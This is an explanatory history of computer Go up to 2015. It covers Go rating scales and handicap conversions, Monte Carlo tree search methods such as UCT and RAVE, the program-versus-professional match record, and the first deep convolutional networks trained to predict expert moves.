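# Computer Go's rise from strong amateur to superhuman play, 2015 to 2017

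## How playing strength in Go is measured

Go players use three scales of playing strength, and converting from one to another is not straightforward. Measuring how much Go programs improved from 2015 to 2017 requires such a scale. In early 2015 the best programs still played only like strong amateurs. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, then beat the professional Fan Hui that October, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had surpassed AlphaGo without learning from any human games.

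### The game, and why chess methods failed

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black moving first. Stones never move once placed. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and is removed when the opponent fills the last one. The ko rule forbids a move that would recreate the position from the player's previous turn, since otherwise both sides could capture and recapture the same stone forever. Players may pass, and the game ends when both do. Each side then counts its territory, roughly the points it occupies or surrounds (rule sets differ in the details), and the larger total wins. Moving first is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 6½ under Japanese rules and 7½ under Chinese, with the half point preventing draws.

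A chess program searches a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again until the game ends. No computer can follow the whole tree, so the program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and works backwards, assuming both sides choose their best moves. Alpha-beta search skips branches that cannot change the answer.

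Go programs had trouble with both looking ahead and scoring. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the average number of possible moves as 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 200 for Go, which still means 1.6 billion lines. Early Go programmers limited their programs to a few plausible moves per turn, but the programs then missed too many good ones.

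Judging who is ahead was at least as serious a problem. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a fair idea. Clark and Storkey (2014) pointed out in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that the number of stones on a Go board is a poor guide, and nobody had found a good substitute. A group of stones may look solid but turn out to be doomed, and the territory around it then changes hands. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) cited the same two difficulties in the first AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Faster machines alone were little help. Nick Wedd, who kept a public list of games between humans and Go programs, wrote in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that extra processing power barely improved the programs from about 2000 to 2006.

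Much of the later progress came from neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns an input (here a board position) into an output, such as a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time over many examples, so that the outputs get closer to the desired ones.

### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateurs usually state their strength as a kyu or dan grade. Kyu grades run from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, and the amateur dan grades above them run from 1 up to about 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that the top grades sit closer together than the lower ones, and that the whole professional scale may span only two or three amateur grades. Because 9 dan is the highest grade, a world champion and an ordinary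 9-dan professional hold the same rank even if one regularly beats the other.

The difference between two players' amateur grades is roughly the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs to win about half the games. A 3-dan player, for example, would give a 1-dan player two stones. The weaker player takes Black and places the handicap stones, commonly two to nine, on the board before White's first move, and White gives up komi.

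A two-stone handicap is worth only about a stone and a half. In an even game, Black moves first and White gets about 7 points of komi. Removing the komi makes Black about 7 points better off, and Go players call this a one-stone handicap, although Black has no extra stone on the board. A full extra move is worth about 14 points, so the "one-stone" handicap is worth half a stone. Each further stone adds a whole one, so a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½.

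### Elo ratings

The third scale comes from chess and bears the name of its inventor, the physicist Arpad Elo. Every player has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how their games will go. If d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, then for the stronger player:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), which is 1/1.562, or 0.64. A gap of 200 points gives 1/1.316, or 0.76, and a gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. The term "expected score" comes from chess, where a draw counts as half a point, and lecture notes from the University at Buffalo distinguish it from the probability of winning. Go has no draws when komi includes a half point, so the expected score equals the probability of winning.

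This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating leaves its predictions unchanged, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) explains. A rating of 3,000 is therefore meaningless without a fixed reference point. Some Go researchers set zero at random play, and others tie the scale to the known rating of some player or program.

### Turning a handicap game into a grade

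Nearly all the evidence about programs before AlphaGo comes from games in which a strong human gave a program a handicap. To plot these games on one graph at computer-go.info, Wedd used the amateur grade as a common unit. He assumed that a handicap stone is worth the same at every level, that one amateur grade equals one stone, and that one professional grade equals a third of a stone. He set a 1-dan professional at amateur 6⅓ dan, which puts a 9-dan professional at amateur 9 dan, a notional grade above the usual amateur range. He counted a handicap of n stones as n − ½ grades.

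The list at computer-go.info records two handicap games that the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun played against programs in March 2015. He gave Crazy Stone three stones and won, then gave DolBaram four stones and lost.

Three handicap stones are worth 2½ ranks, so to have an even chance against Cho, counted as 9 dan, Crazy Stone needed to be about 6½ dan amateur. It lost. Four stones are worth 3½ ranks, so DolBaram needed to be about 5½ dan, and it won. One game proves little, so Wedd left a margin of one stone either way. On his graph, Crazy Stone's loss counts as mild evidence against a strength above 7½ dan, and DolBaram's win as mild evidence against a strength below 4½. Together, the games put the leading programs of early 2015 somewhere around amateur 6 dan, give or take a stone and a half.

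Wedd acknowledged that his data had worse problems than the width of this band. The programs ran on anything from a laptop to more than a thousand processors. Their human opponents held grades from different national and online systems, which he mostly treated as equal. Results also depend on how well the human knows the program. In 1995 two trainee professionals, each about amateur 6 dan, lost to the program HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu who had played many games probing HandTalk for weaknesses, gave it 20 stones and won. Under Wedd's rules, the first result suggests a program of about 7½ kyu or better, and the second a program weaker than about 24 kyu. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been somewhat weaker, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about seventeen grades.

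### Why the scales do not convert cleanly

The value of one stone in Elo points varies, as European tournament records show. The figures below come from *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a 2018 thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19. A contributor there copied out the European Go Database's statistics on even games between 2003 and 2018, which give the percentage of games that players won against opponents one grade above them, and converted those percentages into Elo gaps.

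| Weaker player's grade | Wins against an opponent one grade higher | Approximate Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kyu | 43% | 50 |
| 1 dan | 36% | 100 |
| 3 dan | 34% | 117 |
| 6 dan | 22% | 220 |

Stronger players are more consistent and better at holding on to a small lead, so the same advantage on the board decides more of their games. The percentages depend on players' self-declared grades, and errors in those grades tend to blur the differences. The true gaps may therefore be somewhat larger, but the direction of the trend is hard to doubt.

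The best available estimate for professionals is rougher. François Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016) starts from the statistic that one extra point of komi shifts the result of about 3.1% of professional games. A win rate of 53.1% corresponds to a little under 22 Elo points, and Labelle multiplies this by 14 points per stone to get 302 Elo per stone, which he calls "some bold extrapolation". If that is anywhere near right, a gap of 600 Elo points could mean twelve grades between two club players but only two stones between two professionals. Labelle also noticed that a figure in the paper by Silver and colleagues implies two different rates, 230 Elo per stone in the caption and about 160 on the axis, so converting AlphaGo's rating into stones can give noticeably different answers.

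The rank and Elo scales diverge further as play approaches perfection. Labelle quotes a common guess that a perfect player would be about three ranks above the top professionals. If so, players can gain only a few more stones, but their Elo ratings may keep rising for much longer, because a player who is a point or two better can still win most games. How much longer is unknown. In the discussion *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, gennan, moha and others argued over whether the last few points on the board might each be worth 400 Elo or far more, and did not settle it.

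Even grades are hard to convert to other measures, because one player can hold different grades in different systems. Northeastern University's *Go, Baduk, Weiqi* lists its author's ranks as 2 kyu in the European system, 1 kyu in the American one, 1 dan on the online servers KGS and OGS, and 4 dan on the Chinese server Fox, a range of five grades. Elo points also differ between systems. European Go ratings define 100 points as one grade, whatever the win rate. A table in GoBase's *introduction to the elo rating system* gives a player with a 100-point lead an expected score of 0.69, compared with 0.64 from the formula above. Comparing two ratings therefore requires checking that they define a point the same way.

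Ratings from games between programs need the most caution. Leela Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, rated each new network by its games against the one before. By 2020 its rating had climbed to about 16,000, on a scale where random play is zero, but nobody thinks this reflected a real difference in strength. *SAI* (2019), a paper on a program derived from Leela Zero, reports a belief that such ratings inflate, especially when a new network must win a test match before it replaces the old one. This is plausible because some networks pass the test partly by luck, which raises their rating beyond their actual improvement. An earlier paper from the same project, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), reports that Leela Zero did improve when tested against fixed opponents, so the inflation exaggerated real progress. The SAI researchers played each of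 their own networks against several others of similar strength, which makes the ratings more consistent with one another.

Even with a wider pool of opponents, a single rating per player works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives a counterexample from AlphaGo's development. An experimental version that used a network to judge positions won 70% of its games against another that used a network to propose moves. The move-proposing version beat Zen, a strong rival program, in every game, but Zen won 60% of its games against the position-judging version. Elo ratings fitted to these results gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

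Handicap games are also an unreliable measure of strength, at least for the newer programs. In the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, seberle quoted another member's account of Leela Zero's games against a professional known online as Haylee. The program crushed her in an even game and again when it gave her two stones. The commenter wrote that such results from a human opponent would have suggested another win at three stones, but Haylee won that game easily while Leela Zero played nonsense.

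## Monte Carlo programs reach the amateur dan ranks, 2006 to 2014

Albert Zobrist wrote the first working Go program in 1968, and for almost forty years most later programmers tried to encode what good players know. Their programs relied on databases of thousands of hand-entered patterns covering openings, corner sequences, and tactical tricks. Gelly and Silver (2011) note in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that such a database could take experts years of work. The Many Faces of Go, one of the best of these programs, ran small alpha-beta searches to determine whether individual groups would live or die. It then searched the whole board, using the local results to score positions.

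The programs remained weak. From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation held a yearly computer tournament, and the winning program could play trainee professionals from Taiwan for a further prize. According to the list of human-computer games at computer-go.info, Goliath won the prize for a 17-stone handicap in 1991, and HandTalk won the 11-stone prize in 1997. No program ever won at nine stones, let alone in an even match, for which the prize was 40 million Taiwanese dollars. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) put the strongest hand-written programs at 6 kyu on KGS, an online server where people and programs play ranked games.

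Faster processors did little for these programs because the programs lacked a sound formula for scoring positions, so searching further only produced more positions to misjudge. The size of the board was only part of the problem. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom pointed out that Go on a 9-by-9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess methods still could not beat experienced players. He thought one reason was that a chess program can stop searching once no captures are pending, whereas most Go positions are unsettled even when neither player can capture anything.

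### Judging a position with random games

Coulom's program Crazy Stone judged a position by sampling instead of using a formula. From that position, it played random moves for both sides until the game ended, recorded the winner, and repeated this thousands of times. The share of these rollouts that Black won was its estimate of Black's chances. The method needs almost no knowledge of Go because a finished game is easy to score. The programmer only has to forbid moves that fill a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture, because otherwise the random games would drag on.

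Bernd Brügmann had tried this in 1993 with a program called Gobble. Gelly and Silver estimate its strength at about 25 kyu, and Coulom recalls in *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (2009) that people did not take it seriously.

One drawback is that precise estimates are slow to compute. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, and Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, calculated that an estimate good to one percentage point takes about 10,000 rollouts. In a 2009 talk, he gave a speed of 5,000 rollouts a second on the full board. At that rate, a single turn would take more than eight minutes if the program ran 10,000 rollouts for each of 250 possible moves.

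Plain sampling can also misjudge a move however many rollouts it runs. Suppose a move threatens to capture a large group, but the opponent has one reply that defeats the threat. When replies are chosen at random, that one comes up in about one game in 250, so the move looks excellent.

### How the tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, corrects this by storing the results of earlier rollouts and using them to choose moves in later ones. The program keeps a tree of positions in memory, starting with the current position alone. Beside each position it records how many simulated games have passed through it and how many of those Black won. Every simulation then has four steps:

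1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move for whichever side is to play, and continues until it leaves the stored tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** It plays random or nearly random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. **Backing up the result.** It updates the counts for every stored position that the game passed through, and discards the moves of the rollout.

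In the example above, the opponent's good reply soon builds a better record than the alternatives, so later simulations choose it more and more often and the win rate of the original threat falls. The tree grows deep along the most promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

The program can stop at any moment and play the best move found so far. Programs usually choose the move with the most wins, not the highest win rate, because a high rate may rest on only a few trials. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) compare a move with 7 wins in 10 trials to one with 65,000 wins in 100,000. The second is the safer choice despite its lower win rate.

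Everything depends on what "most promising" means in the selection step. A program that always follows the highest win rate may abandon a good move after one unlucky rollout. A program that divides its rollouts evenly wastes most of them. Statisticians know this as the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and must find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, published in September 2006, applied a known solution to every position in the tree. They called the method UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It selects the move with the highest value of

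score = W/N + c × √(ln T / N)

where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is the number of those that the player to move won, T is the total number of simulations over all moves from that position, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for moves that the program has hardly tried.

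Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues draw a small tree in which Black has three moves, here called X, Y and Z. Black lost the only simulation of X, won 6 of 7 simulations of Y, and won 2 of 3 of Z. The total number of simulations, T, is 11, and ln 11 is about 2.40.

| Move | Wins / simulations | Win rate | √(ln T / N) | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 / 1 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
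| Y | 6 / 7 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Z | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

With c at 1, the program runs its next simulation on Z, although Y has the better record. Whether that simulation is a win or a loss, X then has the highest score, so the program tries it a second time. With c at 0.5, the bonus is smaller and the program stays with Y.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a suitable constant, UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In their tests on artificial game trees with random values, UCT found the right move after about as many simulations as the number of positions alpha-beta had to examine, while plain random sampling kept choosing wrong moves at a substantial rate.

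The proof was of limited help in Go. In those artificial trees, the number of simulations needed grew roughly as the number of moves per turn raised to the power of half the depth. If Go behaved the same way, with 250 moves per turn, reading 20 moves ahead with certainty would take about 10²⁴ simulations. UCT was useful because it often found good moves with far fewer.

### Crazy Stone, MoGo and the return of Go knowledge

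Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone came slightly before UCT and was the first Go program to use MCTS. The original version selected each move with a probability that depended on how likely it was to be better than the current favourite. Coulom found that averaging all the simulations through a position undervalues it, because the average includes replies that a good player would never choose. Using only the value of the best-looking reply has the opposite problem, since with few simulations that reply is often just the luckiest. He therefore backed up a mixture of the two, which moved from the average towards the value of the best reply as simulations accumulated.

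On a 9-by-9 board, this first version won 25% of its games against the free traditional program GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Extra computing time was again making a program stronger, which agrees with the later results from MoGo. Coulom played only 100 games at each setting, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Wedd writes at computer-go.info that UCT's work is easy to divide among many processors.

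Coulom wrote in his first paper that searching the whole 19-by-19 board with one tree "does not seem reasonable", and at first he was right. In his 2007 talk, he put Crazy Stone without patterns at about 10 kyu on the small board and about 30 kyu, a beginner's grade, on the full board. By November 2007, with patterns, it held a rank of 2 kyu on the full board.

Crazy Stone learned these patterns from human games and gave each one an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players. Whenever a human player chose a move, the pattern at that point counted as having beaten the patterns at all the other legal points. The program used small patterns to make its rollouts more realistic. It used 17,000 larger ones to decide which moves to search first, adding other moves only as simulations accumulated.

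Some MCTS programs used knowledge of Go, although such programs have commonly been described as having none. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, some of whom developed the program Fuego, called MCTS "a know-nothing machine" but also described giving programs small patterns and rules about captures. Crazy Stone's rise of some 28 grades suggests that such knowledge mattered a great deal on the full board. Coulom's slides do not separate its effect from that of other changes he may have made, but the rise is so large that the knowledge probably mattered even if those changes contributed.

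MoGo, by Yizao Wang, Sylvain Gelly and others, was the first Go program to use UCT. Its rollouts followed four simple rules, which Gelly and Silver list in order:

1. If the opponent's last move threatens to capture stones at once, try to save them.
2. Otherwise, look at the eight points around that move for a few simple patterns, and play one that matches.
3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
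4. Otherwise, play at random.

These rules do not find the best move. They produce plausible local exchanges, which is enough to make the final results more informative.

MoGo's other major addition was rapid action value estimation (RAVE). Ordinary MCTS learns about a move only from simulations that play it immediately. In Go, a good point is often still good several moves later, so RAVE also counts simulations in which the same player takes that point at any later time. In the three-move example above, Black lost the only simulation that started with X. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues show that Black played X at some stage in nine of the simulations and won seven of them. The RAVE estimate for X is 7/9, or 0.78, so the move looks worth trying again.

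That estimate is quick but often misleading, since a nearby exchange can make a point worthless or urgent. MoGo therefore mixed it with the ordinary win rate and gave it less weight over time. One version used the weight

β = √(k / (3T + k))

with k set to 1,000 or more. When k is 1,000, the RAVE estimate has 98% of the weight after 11 simulations, half after 1,000 and about 6% after 100,000.

Gelly and Silver tested the effect of RAVE on a 9-by-9 board, with 2,300 games against GNU Go at each setting and 3,000 simulations per move. MoGo won 24% of games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it. The win rate rose to 69% when each new move also started with some imaginary wins and losses, based on local shapes that another program had learned through self-play. With 10,000 simulations per move, the win rate reached 82%.

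MoGo with RAVE played best with c set to zero, which removes UCT's exploration bonus, the term on which the proof of convergence depends. Gelly and Silver suggest that deliberate exploration becomes unnecessary because RAVE gathers information about moves the program has not selected. They had tested this only up to tens of thousands of simulations per move, and thought the bonus might help again with millions.

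Yoji Ojima's program Zen combined the same search with more detailed Go knowledge. It became the first program to hold a dan rank in full-board play on KGS. By March 2011 it was 4 dan, which placed it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players, and it reached 5 dan later that year.

### The match record

Professional players soon noticed the change. The games below come from the list at computer-go.info. The last column gives the amateur grade against which the program would have had an even chance of winning, according to Wedd's conversion rules.

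| Date | Human | Program | Handicap | Result | Grade for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan professional | MoGo | 9 stones | MoGo won | 1 kyu |
| September 2008 | Myungwan Kim | MoGo | 7 stones | Kim won 2–0 | 2 dan |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan professional | Crazy Stone | 7 stones | Crazy Stone won | 1 dan |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba | Zen | 6 stones | Zen won | 2 dan |
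| December 2010 | John Tromp, amateur 2 dan | Many Faces of Go | None | Tromp won 4–0 | 2 dan |
| January 2012 | John Tromp | Zen | None | Zen won 3–1 | 2 dan |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | Zen | 5 stones, then 4 | Zen won both | 4½ dan, then 5½ |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan professional | Crazy Stone; Zen | 4 stones | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost | 5½ dan |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan professional | Crazy Stone; Zen | 4 stones | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost | 5½ dan |
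| 2014 | Franz-Josef Dickhut, amateur 6 dan | Crazy Stone | None | Dickhut won 3–1 | 6 dan |

MoGo's nine-stone win in 2008 used a supercomputer with 800 four-core nodes. Four months later, Crazy Stone achieved a comparable result on an eight-core PC. Hardware helped, but much of the early progress evidently came from better programs.

The change of opponent probably accounts for much of the reversal between Tromp's two matches, which were 13 months apart. He played Many Faces of Go in the first, to settle a bet, and Zen in the rerun. Zen was already the stronger program in March 2011, between the two matches, when it held 4 dan on KGS and Many Faces of Go held 2 dan.

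The games in 2013 and 2014 were part of the Densei-sen, or "electronic holy war", an annual event in which the two leading programs from a Japanese computer tournament played a professional. These results are somewhat more trustworthy than HandTalk's in the 1990s, because Monte Carlo programs play with a large random element, so a trap that worked once may not work again.

### Stuck, or only slowing?

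Zen beat a 9-dan professional at four stones in March 2012. Two years later, the best programs still won some games and lost others at that handicap. Crazy Stone lost at three stones in March 2015, so judging by these results alone, progress had nearly stopped.

Ratings from KGS point to steadier improvement. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, followed one of Zen's accounts from 2009 to 2013 and found that it gained close to one dan a year. KGS ratings are based on many more games than a yearly exhibition, though programmers could also upgrade their hardware between games. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues described dramatic progress after about 2005 and slower progress over the previous few years. Progress seems to have slowed but not stopped, at least until 2013. For the last year or so before neural networks, there is too little evidence to tell slow progress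 from none.

Some of the slowdown came from the grading scale itself. In the studies that Grace collected, doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less as the program grew stronger. In the European records from the previous section, one grade corresponds to about 100 Elo points at 1 dan but 220 at 6 dan. A doubling that lifted a 1-dan program by a whole grade would therefore lift a 6-dan program by less than half a grade, and a constant pace in Elo would have looked like a slowdown in grades. This comparison is rough, because Elo gains against other programs do not carry over exactly to games against people.

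The programs were also weak in long sequences where every move has to be right. The clearest case is the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the other can only keep extending it. Human beginners learn to look along the diagonal to see who wins, but a rollout has to play the moves out. If it plays each forced move correctly half the time, it gets through 20 of them about once in a million tries. In one of its seven-stone games against Kim, MoGo pursued a ladder from move 39 to move 73, although Kim's stones had an extra empty point next to them and the chase could not succeed. Coulom had reported in 2006 that most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came from deep tactics such as ladders and long capturing races.

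Fights over the life or death of a group cause similar trouble. When one side can save or kill the group only with an exact sequence of moves, the group lives in some random rollouts and dies in others, although a strong player knows which it will be. A large enough search tree can work out the sequence, but two such fights require a far larger tree because their moves can be interleaved in many different orders. Mueller (2015) cites tests from 2013 in which most programs could resolve one life-and-death fight but not two at once.

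Making the rollouts play stronger moves did not always help. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues explain that rollouts with too little randomness all make the same mistake, so averaging can no longer cancel it out. Stronger rollouts also tend to be slower, which leaves time for fewer of them. Programmers could patch particular errors, as the MoGo team did by adding a rule for the key point inside certain simple enclosed shapes, but other errors always remained.

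The number of possible moves was not the only obstacle, because programs also struggled against professionals on the small 9-by-9 board. Programs had won individual games against professionals on that board since 2007, but they could not do so reliably. In November 2012 three professionals beat Zen 6–0, which Mueller attributes to their deeper reading of the critical lines. Two others beat it 4–0 in February 2014. These results fall short of Schaeffer and colleagues' description of the top 9-by-9 programs as "on a par with the best human players".

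### What people expected

In 1997, two months after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the New York Times suggested that a computer might need a hundred years or more to win at Go. Wei quotes the passage in *Notch one more for computers*.

Monte Carlo search sharply shortened estimates of how long programs would take to match the best human players, but the estimates still varied. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated from the recent trend that programs would catch up in about four years. Michael Bowling, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said it would take at most five. In 2014 Coulom told Wired it would take perhaps ten. Schaeffer and colleagues expected programs to match the top players "eventually" but gave no date. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, before AlphaGo people generally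 expected a win over a professional under tournament conditions to be at least a decade away.

Yamashita was nearly right about the date, since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016, but programs had improved more slowly than he expected. Zen held 5 dan in 2011, and gaining one grade a year would have taken it by 2015 to 9 dan, roughly the level of a top professional. The leading programs were still around 6 dan in March 2015. Coulom's forecast was much further off, although his caution was reasonable because Crazy Stone had just played a second Densei-sen with the same four-stone handicap.

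## Neural networks learn to predict expert moves, 2014 and 2015

Crazy Stone used patterns learned from human games to predict an expert's next move about 35% of the time, and the best similar systems reached 41%. None of these systems played well without a search. Human players rated one at 10 to 15 kyu, according to Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey and a second team, working independently, replaced such patterns with deep neural networks, and their programs played reasonable Go without a search. The second team, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), was mostly from Google and published *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two of its members, Aja Huang and David Silver, went on to work on AlphaGo.

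### From a board to a list of probabilities

Both teams used convolutional networks, which take in the board as a stack of grids, or planes, with one number for each point. Most planes contain only ones and zeros. In Clark and Storkey's version, three planes mark the stones of the player to move, one each for stones with one, two, and at least three liberties (the empty points an opponent must fill to capture them). Three more planes do the same for the opponent's stones, a seventh marks any point that the ko rule forbids, and an eighth marks the edge of the board.

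The first layer of the network passes small grids of weights, called filters, over this stack. A 5-by-5 filter centered on a point covers 25 points in every plane. The network multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The totals for all 361 points form a new plane, which might have high values wherever two stones are in danger of being cut apart. A layer with 128 filters produces 128 new planes, and the next layer applies its own filters to those.

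Each layer widens the area that can affect the result at a given point. With 5-by-5 filters in the first layer and 3-by-3 filters in eleven more, that area extends 2 + 11 = 13 points in every direction, compared with four if the network had only three layers.

The last layer gives every point a score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of point i = e^(zᵢ) / (the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all points j)

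A policy network gives each available point on the board a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only three points were available and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network is trained on positions from human games to give a high probability to the move that the human chose. A program can play a game with it by taking the legal point with the highest probability.

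Deep convolutional networks had recently made image recognition much more accurate. Maddison and colleagues cite a fall in one commonly used error rate from 15.3% in 2012 to 7.0% in 2014. These networks suit Go because they apply the same filters across the whole board, so they can recognize a shape anywhere after learning it in one corner. Clark and Storkey found that networks without convolution were harder to train and performed worse.

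Image networks usually shrink the picture between layers, since the exact position of a cat's ear rarely matters. In Go, moving a stone by one point can kill a group, so Maddison and colleagues kept the full 19-by-19 grid in every layer.

### Three networks and how well they played

A year later, Tian and Zhu (2015) described Facebook's program Darkforest in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. The table compares the three projects' networks playing without search. Pachi is a free Monte Carlo program.

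| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues | Tian and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 81,000 professional, or 86,000 from KGS | 160,000 from KGS | 78,000 mostly professional, or 172,000 from KGS |
| Input planes | 8 | 36 | 21 or 25 |
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Filters per layer | 32 to 64 | 64 to 192 | Mostly 384 |
| Human moves predicted | 41.1% (professional), 44.4% (KGS) | 55.2% | 57.1% |
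| Wins against GNU Go | 85% to 91% | 97% | 98% to 100% |
| Wins against Pachi with 100,000 rollouts per move | Not tested | 11% | 27% to 73% |

Clark and Storkey trained their network in about four days on a single graphics processor, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. They estimated its strength at 4 to 5 kyu, based on rough grades for GNU Go and Fuego. The network won 12% to 14% of its games against Fuego, which had ten seconds per move.

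Larger networks predicted moves better and played much better. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tested, with three layers of 16 filters, predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go. With 128 filters per layer, a three-layer network predicted 48.0% and won 62%, and a twelve-layer network predicted 55.2% and won 97%. Between these last two networks, accuracy rose by only seven percentage points, but by the Elo formula the higher win rate equals a gain of more than 500 points against GNU Go.

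Prediction accuracy is still a poor guide to strength when the networks differ in other ways. Clark and Storkey's network predicted fewer moves than the three-layer network with 128 filters, but beat GNU Go far more often, in 86% of games. One possible reason is that Clark and Storkey did not give their network the previous moves. Human players often reply close to the last move, so a network can score well by learning that habit. Without the previous moves, the accuracy of an earlier network by Sutskever and Nair fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. The networks also differed in depth and training data, which may have affected their results against GNU Go, and Maddison and colleagues left the question open.

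Maddison and colleagues also compared their network with Huang, a 6-dan amateur, who predicted 52% of a sample of moves, plus or minus about six points. The network roughly matched Huang at predicting other people's moves, a much weaker result than playing whole games at his level. In games against Pachi, the network was about even when Pachi used 10,000 rollouts per move and lost 89% of the time when Pachi used 100,000.

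The training games came from KGS players of varying rank, although the abstract describes them as professional, and more were by lower-dan players than by higher ones. To avoid imitating mainly the weaker players, the team used nine of the 36 input planes for the rank of the player to move. They could then set the rank during play. Against a fixed opponent, the same network won 49% of its games when set to 1 dan and 68% when set to 9 dan.

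Building the board's symmetry into a network helped less as networks grew. A good move remains good when the whole position is rotated or reflected, so Clark and Storkey constrained their network's weights to match this symmetry. Without the constraint, a medium-sized version was almost two percentage points less accurate. Maddison and colleagues found that a similar constraint raised accuracy by one point in a three-layer network but did not improve a six-layer one. The larger network had apparently learned the symmetry from its training data, which included rotated and reflected positions.

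Tian and Zhu trained their best networks to predict the next three moves instead of one, which raised the win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points but barely changed the accuracy for the next move. Network size probably mattered more. A narrower network with about as many weights as Maddison and colleagues' network won 43% or 56% of its games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, depending on whether Pachi could also search during its opponent's turns. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 47%, and the best full-sized Darkforest network won 94%.

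Darkforest also played thousands of games against people on KGS, which gives a better idea of its strength than matches between programs. The first version settled around 1 dan, which Kierulf (2015) called impressive in *Go at Facebook*. The best version without search reached a stable 3 dan. According to a forum summary of an interview with Tian (*Deep Zen Go*), Darkforest was a one-man project started from scratch in 2015.

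### Adding search

A policy network can greatly reduce the number of moves a search has to consider. Maddison and colleagues' network ranked the expert's move among its top ten choices 94% of the time. With ten choices per turn, looking four moves ahead means 10,000 lines of play instead of 3.9 billion. If the misses were independent, the ten choices would include the expert's move at all four turns about 78% of the time.

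The network was too slow to keep up with the tree search. It took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, or about 850 positions a second, while the search ran 47,000 rollouts a second. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while a graphics processor worked through each batch, and added the network's recommendations to the tree when they were ready. With 100,000 rollouts per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

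Tian and Zhu instead made the search wait for the network's output at every position in the tree, which allowed far fewer rollouts. With only 1,000 rollouts per move, the combined program beat the original Darkforest network in 85% of games when it considered up to 20 moves per turn, and in 92% when it considered three. Their strongest network gained less from search, winning 63% and 79% at the same settings.

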